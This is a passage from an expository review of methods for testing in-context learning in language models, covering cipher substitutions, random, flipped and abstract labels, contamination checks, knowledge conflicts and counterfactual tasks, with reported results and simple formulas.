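The comparison condition has no inverse. Each time a piece from S occurs, the program draws a new substitute at random from S, so "love" may become "today" in one review and "engine" in the next. Nothing about the substitution is then learnable, and Fang and colleagues take the difference as their measure of learning:

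gap = accuracy with the fixed cipher − accuracy with random substitutes.

To make the conditions comparable, both ciphers change the same pieces, leaving the same words readable, and replace each piece with one of roughly equal frequency. The program sorts the vocabulary into ten bands by frequency in Wikipedia and swaps pieces only within a band. Neither cipher changes punctuation or spaces. Where possible, the demonstrations contain ciphered pieces that also occur in the query, so the model has a chance to learn the relevant part of the mapping.

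The table gives accuracy with 20 demonstrations, first with random substitutes and then with the fixed cipher. In SST-2 and Amazon, the model judges whether a review is positive or negative. In HellaSwag, it chooses the best of four continuations of a text, and in WinoGrande, it chooses which of two nouns fills a blank.

| Dataset (share of vocabulary changed) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
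|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

All four models scored higher with the fixed cipher than with random substitutes on both review tasks, by 3.0 to 7.6 points. The comparison is essential because a model can score well without deciphering anything. Gemma 2 classified 85.0 per cent of the Amazon reviews correctly with the fixed cipher and 80.8 per cent with random substitutes, which cannot be deciphered. Readable words such as "hope" or "anymore" can still reveal the sentiment, and the unchanged labels "positive" and "negative" reveal the task. The 85.0 per cent alone would therefore greatly overstate how much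 the model had learned from the demonstrations.

The other two datasets gave mixed results. Qwen2.5 gained 9.5 points on HellaSwag, the largest gain in the table, while Gemma 2 lost half a point. Gemma 2 showed no meaningful gain on WinoGrande, and OLMo showed none on either dataset. Fang and colleagues mark OLMo's 0.2-point gain on HellaSwag as statistically significant by McNemar's test, but on about 1,000 questions that is a net change of two right answers. The test statistic therefore cannot exceed 2, and the threshold for significance is 3.84. The test may have compared which options the model chose instead of how many answers were right.

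### Little learning or a hard task?

A gap near zero can have several causes. OLMo scored about 26 per cent on HellaSwag under both ciphers, and random choice among four options gives 25. A model that cannot do the task cannot show a benefit from the fixed cipher. Gemma 2 scored well above chance on WinoGrande, but the cipher changed only a tenth of the vocabulary, leaving little to decipher. Gemma 2's result on HellaSwag is better evidence of a failure to learn, because it scored above chance and the cipher changed three times as much of the vocabulary.

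Positive gaps are just as hard to read as amounts. Fang and colleagues argue that ciphering makes a task harder in itself, so a modest gain need not mean that learning from context is weak. It helps to express the gap as a share of the accuracy that the random substitutes destroyed:

recovered share = (fixed − random) / (original − random).

If Llama 3.1 classified 95 per cent of the unciphered Amazon reviews correctly, the gap of 7.6 points would mean that it recovered about a quarter of the loss (7.6/30.3). This fraction puts tasks of different difficulty on a common scale, but it doesn't separate a failure to learn the mapping from a failure to apply it.

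Changing the number of demonstrations is more informative, because a model that learns from them should learn more when it is given more of them. These are the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Dataset | 5 demonstrations | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Amazon | 4.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| HellaSwag | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

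The gaps for the two review tasks grow, which is good evidence that the model learns something from the demonstrations. The gaps for HellaSwag and WinoGrande do not grow, so they may come from something else.

One candidate explanation is repetition within a single question. In an example from HellaSwag, a man sits at a piano, and two of the possible continuations mention the piano again. The fixed cipher turns "piano" into "titled" every time, so a model can still detect the word that the question and those continuations share. Random substitutes would usually hide this repetition. The fixed cipher could therefore help even a model that had learned nothing from the demonstrations.

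A run without demonstrations would measure this effect. A stricter control would use a different mapping for each demonstration and for the query, keeping the mapping fixed within each item. The query would still contain repetition, but the demonstrations would no longer teach its mapping. If the model performed better with a single mapping throughout than in this control, the advantage would have to come from learning across items.

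A model can also learn from ciphered reviews without deciphering them. If the cipher replaces "love" with "today", and "today" keeps appearing in positive reviews, the model can link "today" directly to "positive" without recovering "love". Choosing demonstrations that share ciphered pieces with the query makes this easier. The model is still learning a new rule from its context, but a simpler one than the cipher's inverse. This method does not work on HellaSwag because the right answers differ from question to question.

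Fang and colleagues looked for signs of decipherment inside Llama 3.1 8B by examining which words its intermediate layers favoured just before each ciphered word. With the fixed cipher, the later layers came to rank the substitute above the original as examples accumulated, but there was no such trend with random substitutes. This difference is consistent with decipherment, but a word that recurs in a prompt may become more probable through repetition alone.

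Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B version under both ciphers, but the two models' gaps were similar in size. Higher accuracy on ciphered text therefore does not by itself show that a model learned more from the demonstrations.

### New answers to familiar questions

A tester can also keep the inputs and change the answers. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses such tasks to compare three accounts of in-context learning. In the first, the model selects a task from its training. In the second, it applies a general learning algorithm, acquired in training, to the demonstrations. In the third, it combines known tasks into a new one.

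Their response-altered tasks replace each answer with a random word, so a film review labelled "negative" might instead be labelled "bar". This pairing is very unlikely to occur in training data, so a model that can only select whole tasks from training should score at chance. Llama 2 70B scored at chance with very few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, its score rose above 80 per cent and matched its score with ordinary labels on two of the three datasets. Scores are macro F1, which weights every class equally.

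Li and colleagues then reversed the manipulation with prompt-altered tasks, which keep the answers but consistently transform all the input text, including template words such as "Review". A general learning algorithm should be able to learn these tasks too, because the demonstrations still determine a rule. But Llama 2 70B scored near or below chance however many demonstrations it received.

A failure like this means little unless the task can be learned from the material provided. Li and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on word counts from the same demonstrations. It scored about 50 per cent, compared with 41 for random guessing. The altered task was learnable, but only slightly from that number of examples, so the language model failed to reach a low target. Its failure is good evidence that it is not a general-purpose learner that works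 equally well on any input. It is weaker evidence about inputs that remain partly readable, like Fang and colleagues' ciphered reviews, where Llama 3.1's gap was largest when the cipher changed about half of the vocabulary.

The combination account would explain why new answers are much easier than new inputs. A model can classify the review in the familiar way and then translate "negative" into "bar". To test this, Li and colleagues gave the model the translation step alone, as pairs of old and new labels. Across 500 random mappings, its score on this step correlated with its score on the full task at 0.32 to 0.42. This is modest support for the account, and some of the correlation could arise because certain words are hard to produce in either setting.

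The translation step also depends on what the model has already learned in training. On DBpedia, a dataset with many more classes, Llama 2 70B averaged 59.8 per cent on random label mappings, even though every pair required for the task had appeared in the demonstrations. It averaged 95.8 per cent when the new labels were synonyms of the old ones and 84.5 per cent when they were antonyms. A simple linear model trained on the same random pairs reached 99.9 per cent, so the pairs contained enough information to learn the mapping.

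Some mappings that look arbitrary may be chains of familiar steps. Li and colleagues got from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or" by moving repeatedly from a word to a synonym. This makes the combination account plausible but hard to refute, since a long enough chain could connect almost any two words. Accuracy did fall as the chains grew longer, as the account predicts.

Success on a response-altered task shows that the model used the new pairing of inputs and answers, but not that it learned to tell good reviews from bad ones, because that part of the task is carried over from the original.

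### Invented laws, manuals and experiments

Demonstrations of a classification task can teach only simple rules. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses long documents to test whether models can learn and apply new knowledge. A model might be given the legal system of a fictional country and asked to judge a case, or given the manual of an invented drone system and asked for a safe flight plan. The benchmark contains 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and experts took about 20 hours to write each context and its tasks.

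The experts obtained new material by inventing it, altering real content such as historical events or technical definitions, or using recent and specialised content that models were unlikely to know. The last method gives the weakest guarantee that the material is new. A rare specialised manual may still be in the training data, and a recent document stops being new once developers train models on later text.

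Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7 per cent. Scores have risen slowly since. *Learning to Learn from Context*, which appeared in September 2026, reports 27.6 per cent for Tencent's Hy4-preview and 27.0 per cent for Kimi-K3. Its comparison leaves out the flagship models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Low scores do not mean that models ignore the documents most of the time. A solution counts only if it meets every one of a list of criteria, on average 16.6 per task. As *ContextGuard* (2026) points out, a model can follow the main line of reasoning correctly and still fail because of a few scattered requirements. If a model met each criterion independently with probability q, it would solve an average task with probability q^16.6. A score of 23.7 per cent would then correspond to

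q = 0.237^(1/16.6) = 0.92.

Real criteria are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. GPT-5.1's true rate per criterion may therefore be well below 92 per cent, but it is certainly far above 23.7 per cent.

The material is also difficult for reasons other than its novelty. Of GPT-5.1's failed solutions, 55.3 per cent overlooked part of the context, 61.5 per cent misapplied part of it, and 35.3 per cent broke a formatting rule, with many failing in more than one way. Success rates fell as the inputs became longer, and were about six percentage points lower on tasks that required the model to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulation than on tasks that stated the rules. Measuring how much of the difficulty comes from novelty would require a comparison with equally long and complex tasks on familiar subjects.

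Training on similar tasks also raises the score. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent on CL-bench after training on about 10,000 synthetic tasks, and to 24.6 per cent after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The tasks followed 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject categories. After the first stage, the model's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, also rose from 57.7 to 71.7. Part of the gain on CL-bench may therefore come from following instructions about format and content more closely, rather than from a greater ability to learn new facts.

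### Checking that the material is new

A tester can rarely prove that a text was absent from the training data. Many developers do not publish their data, and even when they do, an exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Fang and colleagues regard approximate matching against training corpora as brittle, which is one reason they chose to transform tasks instead of searching for new ones. Niu and colleagues cite a survey that found contamination of 1 to 45 per cent in widely used benchmarks.

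The usual alternative is to remove the context and see whether the model can still answer. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9 per cent of a sample of 1,000 CL-bench tasks in this condition, according to *ContextGuard*. This confirms that memory alone almost never solves a whole task, but the strict scoring hides any partial contribution. Under the same simple assumption of independent criteria, 0.9 per cent corresponds to

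q = 0.009^(1/16.6) = 0.75.

A model could in principle meet three quarters of the criteria without the document and still solve almost no tasks. Some criteria concern tone or format, which a model can satisfy without special knowledge.

*Learning to Learn from Context* therefore compares the share of criteria that a model meets with and without the document. Writing these shares as p₊ and p₋, the procedure accepts a question only if

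p₊ ≥ 0.60, p₋ ≤ 0.30 and p₊ − p₋ ≥ 0.40.

The first condition checks that the question can be answered with the document, the second that it cannot be answered from memory, and the third that the document makes a substantial difference. The procedure initially rejected 32.5 per cent of the generated questions, although a language model had already changed the names and numbers in every document. Some of the rejected questions were too easy without the document, and others were too hard even with it.

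The same idea works with simpler tests. For the dorrin, the tester would ask for its colour without the description and discard the item if the model chose "purple" more often than the other colours. A tester who discards items this way should report how many, since a model may do unusually well on the ones that remain.

### Context as a trigger for memorised text

A model may have memorised the answer to a question even if it cannot answer that question without context. For example, no one can answer "What is the maximum message length?" without knowing which technical standard it refers to. If the tester adds the standard's first page, the model may recognise the document and recall the number from training, even when the page does not contain it. The score then rises from zero, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model found the answer in the text.

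In the notation of the first section, p(a | x) is low and p(a | x, t) is high, yet the answer comes from the weights because the context triggers recall of memorised text. Comparing scores with and without context cannot detect this, because the trigger is present only when the context is.

Demonstrations from a published dataset could have the same effect by helping a model recall other items from it. A 2024 study by Golchin and colleagues, which Niu and colleagues discuss, found that performance correlated very strongly with memorisation in cases where adding demonstrations to the prompt improved performance. This gives reason to suspect recall but does not establish that the demonstrations triggered it, because common kinds of text may be both easier to memorise and easier to classify. Niu and colleagues accept that memorisation may explain much of what earlier work called in-context learning,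 but they take their results on random-word tasks as evidence that models can also use new patterns.

A tester can check directly for triggered recall by adding context that identifies the source but omits the answer, such as a title, an opening paragraph or a few demonstrations from the same dataset. If accuracy is much higher than with an equally long text from another source, the model is probably recalling the answer or inferring it from related knowledge. An invented document with the same structure can help distinguish recall from inference, because the model has nothing about it to recall.

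Changing the answers in the document gives a more decisive test. *Learning to Learn from Context* describes an audit in which a model correctly answered every question about a well-known technical standard without seeing it. After the researchers rewrote the standard with different names and numbers, the model's score without the document fell almost to zero, because its memorised answers no longer matched. A model that answers correctly when given the rewritten document has to be using the new text.

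A number changed in rewriting may contradict a calculation elsewhere in the document, so someone has to check that the new version still makes sense. A model that reads a wholly fictional standard without difficulty could also fail on a rewritten one because it keeps using the memorised values. Testing the model on both kinds of document helps show whether it fails because it cannot use new information or because it does not set aside what it memorised.

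## Changing the labels in the demonstrations

Demonstrations are easier to rewrite than a whole document, because a tester can keep every input and change only its label. For example, a prompt might contain film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by the query "A warm, funny film". The table shows two of these demonstrations in four versions, with the answer each explanation predicts.

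| Labels | "The cast is superb" | "I walked out halfway" | Task recognition | Task learning | Fixed association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | positive | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | positive | no stable answer | positive |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative | positive |
| Abstract | foo | bar | foo or bar, at chance | foo | positive |

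Only task learning depends on how the demonstrations pair reviews with labels. A fixed association gives "positive" whatever the demonstrations contain, so its answer differs from task recognition's only in the last row.

Language models rarely rely on fixed associations alone when the labels in the demonstrations change. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave four models descriptions of animals labelled with nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". The correct answer, "dog", received less than 0.2 per cent of the probability, while the five nonsense labels together received 42 to 67 per cent. The demonstrations evidently determine which words are candidates for the answer. Most of the research concerns how the model chooses among them.

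### Random labels cost little

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the label of every demonstration with a random one. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. They count the six models as 12 because they scored each in two ways, by which label is most probable given the input and by which label makes the input most probable.

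Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When a model had to predict the label from the input, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than randomly assigning the real ones. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences also lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, while the link between inputs and labels comes from training. Pan and colleagues later called this task recognition.

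In a task with two classes, however, about half of random labels are right, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong, which in such a task means flipping them. With these labels, MetaICL, a model trained specifically to use demonstrations, kept 92 per cent of the benefit of demonstrations in classification. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model without that training, lost nearly 10 points. GPT-J therefore depended more on the pairing of inputs with labels than the result with random labels suggested.

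The averages also hide large differences. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Some models were no better than guessing on many datasets even with true labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. If a model is at chance on half the datasets and loses 6 points on the others, its average loss is only 3 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined these experiments and found that the insensitivity to labels was not consistent across settings.

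### Larger models follow the pairing

In 2023, two studies added abstract labels and a wider range of model sizes. Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition and abstract labels to measure task learning. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more demonstrations, and even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well with abstract labels as with true ones.

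The prompts with random labels described the task in natural wording, while those with abstract labels used a minimal format, so a difference in score between the two conditions could come from the wording as well as the labels. The growth within the abstract condition is better evidence of task learning, because the format stayed the same. That growth was slower on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) than on sentiment.

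Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped an increasing share of the labels in six two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers by the original meaning of the labels, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations would score below 50 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with true labels to 22.5 per cent with flipped ones. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7 per cent, the share it got wrong with true labels. GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, and smaller models often stayed above it.

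Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, versions further trained to follow instructions. The extra training raised accuracy with abstract labels, by 9.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. But no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance with flipped labels, while an ordinary PaLM model fell to 31 per cent. Instruction training seems to have strengthened both the models' ability to learn a pairing and their preference for the labels' ordinary meaning.

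### Probabilities reveal more than accuracy

Suppose random labels reduce a model's probability of the correct answer, "positive", from 0.95 to 0.60. Accuracy stays the same, but the log probability falls from −0.05 to −0.51. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth therefore measured probabilities as well as accuracy in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023). They also varied the number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the context. This took no extra runs, because a language model predicts every item in its context. Its prediction of the tenth label shows how it performs after nine demonstrations.

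Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks. When a model could do a task with true labels, random labels nearly always made its predictions worse. For LLaMA 2 70B, the average log probability of the right label fell by 0.51 on film reviews, 0.80 on news topics and 0.04 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. A fall of 0.51 corresponds to dividing the probability by about 1.7. They suggest that the 2022 study found smaller effects because it measured only accuracy, used 16 demonstrations, included only one model above 20 billion weights and covered tasks on which some models were near chance.

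They also asked models to decide which of two authors of the paper had written a private message, a task that no model could have fully recognised from training. All models but one scored above chance. A model may know in general how writing styles differ, but it could learn which style belonged to which author only from the demonstrations.

With flipped labels, accuracy on the new mapping rose well above chance, but the models remained less certain than with true labels. For LLaMA 2 70B, entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability, was higher by 0.17 on film reviews and by 1.00 on news topics. The maximum entropy with four topics is 1.39. The curves levelled off, so Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations could not fully overcome preferences from training. This is good evidence that the effect lasts over the context lengths they tested, but the curves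 could still rise in much longer contexts.

### Adding preference and evidence

A simple sum reconciles most of these results. Let s be the log odds of the right label due to the label words' ordinary meaning, and let e be the log odds added by the pairing in the demonstrations. The log odds of the original answer are then s + e with true labels and s − e with flipped labels. Random labels remove e on average, and abstract labels remove s. The table gives the probability of the original answer when s = 2 or, for abstract labels, the probability of the corresponding new label.

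| Labels | Log odds | Weak evidence (e = 1) | Strong evidence (e = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | s + e | 95% | 99% |
| Random | s | 88% | 88% |
| Flipped | s − e | 73% | 27% |
| Abstract | e | 73% | 95% |

With weak evidence, the model's most probable answer stays the same when the labels change, so counting right answers makes the labels look almost irrelevant, even though the probabilities change. With strong evidence, the model follows the flipped labels. A model can therefore use the pairing of inputs and labels long before the evidence is strong enough to flip its answers. Real models behave less regularly, because s and e differ between items and random labels may also lower a model's confidence in general.

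A tester can estimate both terms from the same prompts with true and flipped labels. Let M be the log probability of the label that the demonstrations call for, minus that of the other label. Then

e = (M with true labels + M with flipped labels)/2,

s = (M with true labels − M with flipped labels)/2.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, draw the same distinction inside base language models. They found that one part of the margin follows the demonstrations and another follows word meaning, and that different components carry the two parts. If the parts are about equal in size, they cancel when the labels are flipped, and the model scores near 50 per cent even though it has used the demonstrations and kept its knowledge of the words. This may explain GPT-3's chance-level scores with flipped labels. Abstract labels help to settle such a case, because a model that can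 use the pairing of inputs and labels should still do well with them.

### Predicting when the answer flips

The same idea can predict how many demonstrations a model needs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in November 2025, treat the prompt as evidence for one of two hypotheses. For flipped labels, c is the hypothesis that the new mapping applies. Its log odds are

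log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

and the probability of an answer that fits c is 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The terms are as follows.

- **N** is the number of demonstrations in the prompt x.
- **b** is the log odds of c before any demonstrations. It is negative when training favours the ordinary meaning of the labels.
- **γ** sets how strongly the demonstrations count.
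- **α** makes each further demonstration count for less. With α = 0, evidence would grow in proportion to N.
- **m** is the size of a vector that the researchers add to the model's internal state to push it towards c, and **a** is the effect of each unit of m. Without this intervention, m = 0.

The answer becomes more likely than not to follow the new mapping when the log odds reach zero. For a negative b and no intervention, this happens at

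N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With the invented values b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, N* is about 20. The probability of a flipped answer is 8 per cent after 5 demonstrations, 18 per cent after 10, 52 per cent after 20 and 93 per cent after 40. A tester who stopped at 10 would probably conclude that the model could not flip its labels. Doubling b to −8 more than doubles N*, to about 53, because later demonstrations add less.

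Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on prompts that led models to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98. They also flipped the three labels in a dataset of financial news, where the correlation was 0.96 and the model needed many more demonstrations. They fitted a, b, γ and α to average results from each task, then predicted results for values of m left out of the fit. The test supports the shape of the curve, but it does not show that the equation can predict a new task's flipping point in advance.

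The equation also conflicts with Kossen and colleagues' view of long prompts. It implies that enough consistent demonstrations will bring the probability as close to 1 as desired, whereas a permanent preference would stop it at a lower level. A decisive test would increase the number of demonstrations well past N* and check whether the probability levels off below the level it reaches with true labels.

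### Newer and smaller models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) argues that small models cannot flip their labels. The study covers eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, eight tasks and up to eight demonstrations. Its main measure is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. That share was exactly zero, but it had to be, because the two labels always differ.

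The share of answers that match the flipped label is more informative. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentages. The last three columns show results with eight flipped demonstrations, and "Neither" is 100 minus the other two.

| Task | No demonstrations: original label | Original label | Flipped label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0.0 |
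| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 60.9 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

The flipped demonstrations changed many answers on film reviews but brought the model only to about chance. On news topics they mostly disrupted its answers, since a random choice among four topics would match the flipped label 25 per cent of the time. On duplicate questions they raised accuracy measured against the original labels, possibly because they helped the model recognise the task. Eight demonstrations therefore did not teach this model a consistent new mapping, though more might. Each prompt also opened with an instruction to classify the text by the ordinary labels, so the instruction and the demonstrations conflicted.

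In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested whether the ability depends on attention by comparing seven models with about a billion weights each. Some were transformers, some were state-space models, which carry a compressed summary of the context forward as they read, and some were hybrids of the two. When the labels were flipped and answers were scored by the new mapping, the demonstrations improved every model's score. The models with attention gained most as the number of demonstrations grew.

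These gains are evidence of learning only if the final score exceeds both chance and the score without demonstrations. A model that classifies 70 per cent of reviews correctly without demonstrations scores 30 per cent by the flipped mapping. If the demonstrations merely reduce it to random guessing, its score rises to 50 per cent, a gain of 20 points without any learning. The study's test with ordinary scoring gives a clearer result. All seven models were sensitive to the share of wrong labels on tasks such as sentiment and hate speech, so insensitivity to labels is not a general property of small models.

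The preference for ordinary meanings also appears in larger models. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed a model's internal activity by either setting random parts of it to zero (dropout) or adding random numbers to it (noise). Demonstrations taught the model to name the disturbance, with the names either correct or swapped. The control swapped two neutral labels, "X" and "Y". The comparison indicated a preference for the correct names in Qwen3-32B and a much weaker one in Gemma 4 31B.

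*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Sixteen demonstrations made Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B much more likely to give the right colour or count for images that contradicted what the models had learned to expect. But in these tasks the query image contains the right answer, and the demonstrations may only lead the model to rely on the image. Flipped labels are harder because the model has to use a familiar word in the opposite sense.

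### Recognition and learning during training

Researchers can also use random and abstract labels to track the two abilities during training. In *Investigating the Pre-training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 16 versions of each model, saved at different points in training. They report competition when accuracy rises with one type of label and falls with the other, each by more than one percentage point. They measure its intensity by dividing the fall by the rise, so a 2-point fall in recognition and a 4-point rise in learning give an intensity of 0.5.

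These opposite movements occurred in every model with a reported count, and in some models at more than half of the steps. Across ten models, the average intensity of competition had a correlation of −0.714 with final accuracy on ordinary demonstrations. Larger Pythia models generally showed less intense competition, and models trained on more data showed it later.

The evidence that one ability grows at the other's expense is suggestive at best. Two accuracies that fluctuate independently, with rises and falls equally likely, would move in opposite directions about half the time. The correlation is based on only ten models, six of them from one family, and its 95 per cent interval is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.15. Size could also explain the correlation, since larger models tend to have both less competition and higher accuracy. Comparing several training runs of the same model would help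 separate these possibilities.

### The demonstration shortcut

The demonstrations in a prompt can push a model towards a label even when their own labels are correct and balanced. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J an article about video games that belonged under "technology". They used two prompts with the same labels in the same order but different demonstration texts. The model answered "business" when the texts were mostly related to business, and "sports" when they were related to sport. The researchers call this the demonstration shortcut, in which the model relies on what the demonstrations' texts suggest to it instead of on how they pair inputs with labels.

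Their correction estimates this lean and divides it out. For each of the K demonstrations, the model predicts the label of its input xᵢ from the other demonstrations, which gives probabilities Pᵢ(y). It then does the same with the words of xᵢ in random order, which gives Rᵢ(y). The average lean towards label y is

B(y) = (1/K) Σᵢ [λPᵢ(y) + (1 − λ)Rᵢ(y)],

where λ, normally 0.5, balances the two predictions. The corrected answer is the label with the highest value of P(y | query, demonstrations)/B(y). Suppose the model gives "sports" a probability of 0.50 and "technology" 0.35, but its average leans are 0.40 and 0.20. The ratios are 1.25 and 1.75, so the answer changes to "technology".

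Over 27 datasets, this correction raised GPT-J's average F1 score from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with abstract ones. F1 combines the share of a class's items that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The choice of text matters, since estimating part of the lean from "N/A" instead of the shuffled words gave scores of only 0.49 and 0.38.

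B(y) is the same for every query that follows the same demonstrations. The correction therefore moves the boundary between labels, but it can't teach the model a new mapping. In a two-class task, it doesn't change how the queries rank from most to least "positive". The gain with abstract labels suggests that GPT-J had already learned more of the mapping than its raw answers showed. For a test of task use, the tester should report results with and without the correction.

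### Constructing the labels

Random labels can match the true ones too often by chance. In a two-class task with 16 demonstrations, at least 11 labels will be right in about one prompt in ten, and such a prompt still teaches the true mapping to some extent. The labels can also all come out the same, which happens in one prompt in eight with four demonstrations and one in 128 with eight. Liu found that Qwen3-8B classified 42 per cent of the dog descriptions correctly when seven of the eight demonstrations had the label "cat", but none when all eight did. The tester can avoid both problems by giving each label to half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so that the pairing carries no information in any prompt.

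A model may also work out the new mapping but still answer "positive" because it treats the flipped labels as annotation mistakes. The tester can add an instruction to use the labels exactly as the examples do, without stating the mapping. If the answers then flip, the model could already work out the mapping from the demonstrations. In tests by Kossen and colleagues, instructions that explained the flipped labels helped at first but made no difference once there were many demonstrations, so suspected mistakes are unlikely to account for the whole lasting preference.

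Even abstract labels can be biased towards a class. Pan and colleagues found that "0" was biased towards negative reviews, so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt. Kossen and colleagues tested both assignments of "A" and "B" and found them about equally easy to learn. Averaging the margin M over both assignments cancels any constant bias, just as it separates e from s above.

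Even with neutral labels, a model can infer the task from the inputs. As with Li and colleagues' altered answers, it may already sort film reviews by sentiment and only need to learn which group is "foo". Two classes can be matched to two labels in only two ways, so one correct demonstration is enough to choose between them, while ten classes can be matched to ten labels in about 3.6 million ways. Having more classes makes the matching harder to learn, but the model may already know the classes. To test whether it can learn the classes too, the tester needs to use a distinction that the inputs do not suggest, such as who wrote a private message, or change the inputs, as in Fang and colleagues' ciphers.

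## Contradicting facts the model already knows

A tester can give the model a passage that contradicts a fact it learned in training, much as flipped labels contradict the ordinary meaning of a word. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this with entity substitution in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their passages reports that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout, and the model must then answer "Who did US fight in world war 1?"

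The test has four steps.

1. The tester asks the question without a passage and keeps it only if the model gives the expected answer.
2. The tester edits a passage so that it supports a different answer.
3. The model answers the same question with the edited passage in its context.
4. The tester sorts the reply as a context answer ("Taiwan"), a memory answer ("Germany") or neither.

With m memory answers and c context answers, the usual summary is

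memory share = m / (m + c).

The share leaves out replies of neither kind, so the tester should report those separately.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a language model they trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. It gave the memorised answer up to 20 per cent of the time after training on search-engine questions, and up to 75 per cent of the time after training on questions about news articles. On familiar questions, the share of memorised answers rose from under 15 per cent in a model with 60 million weights to at least 50 per cent in one with 11 billion.

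These shares depend heavily on what training rewarded. The retrieved passages did not always contain the answer, so the model sometimes had to rely on memory, and training with less relevant passages raised the memory share. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the memory share on training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

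Besides contradicting facts, a tester can change the rules of a familiar task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One was two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, 35 + 47 is 83, but a model that still adds in base 10 answers 82. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped.

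A model could fail such a task because it did not understand the new rule, so each task came with a simpler comprehension check. For base 9, the check asked for the number after a given one. The number after 38 is 40, and a model that answers 39 is still counting in base 10.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did consistently worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. Arithmetic accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed its gap but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

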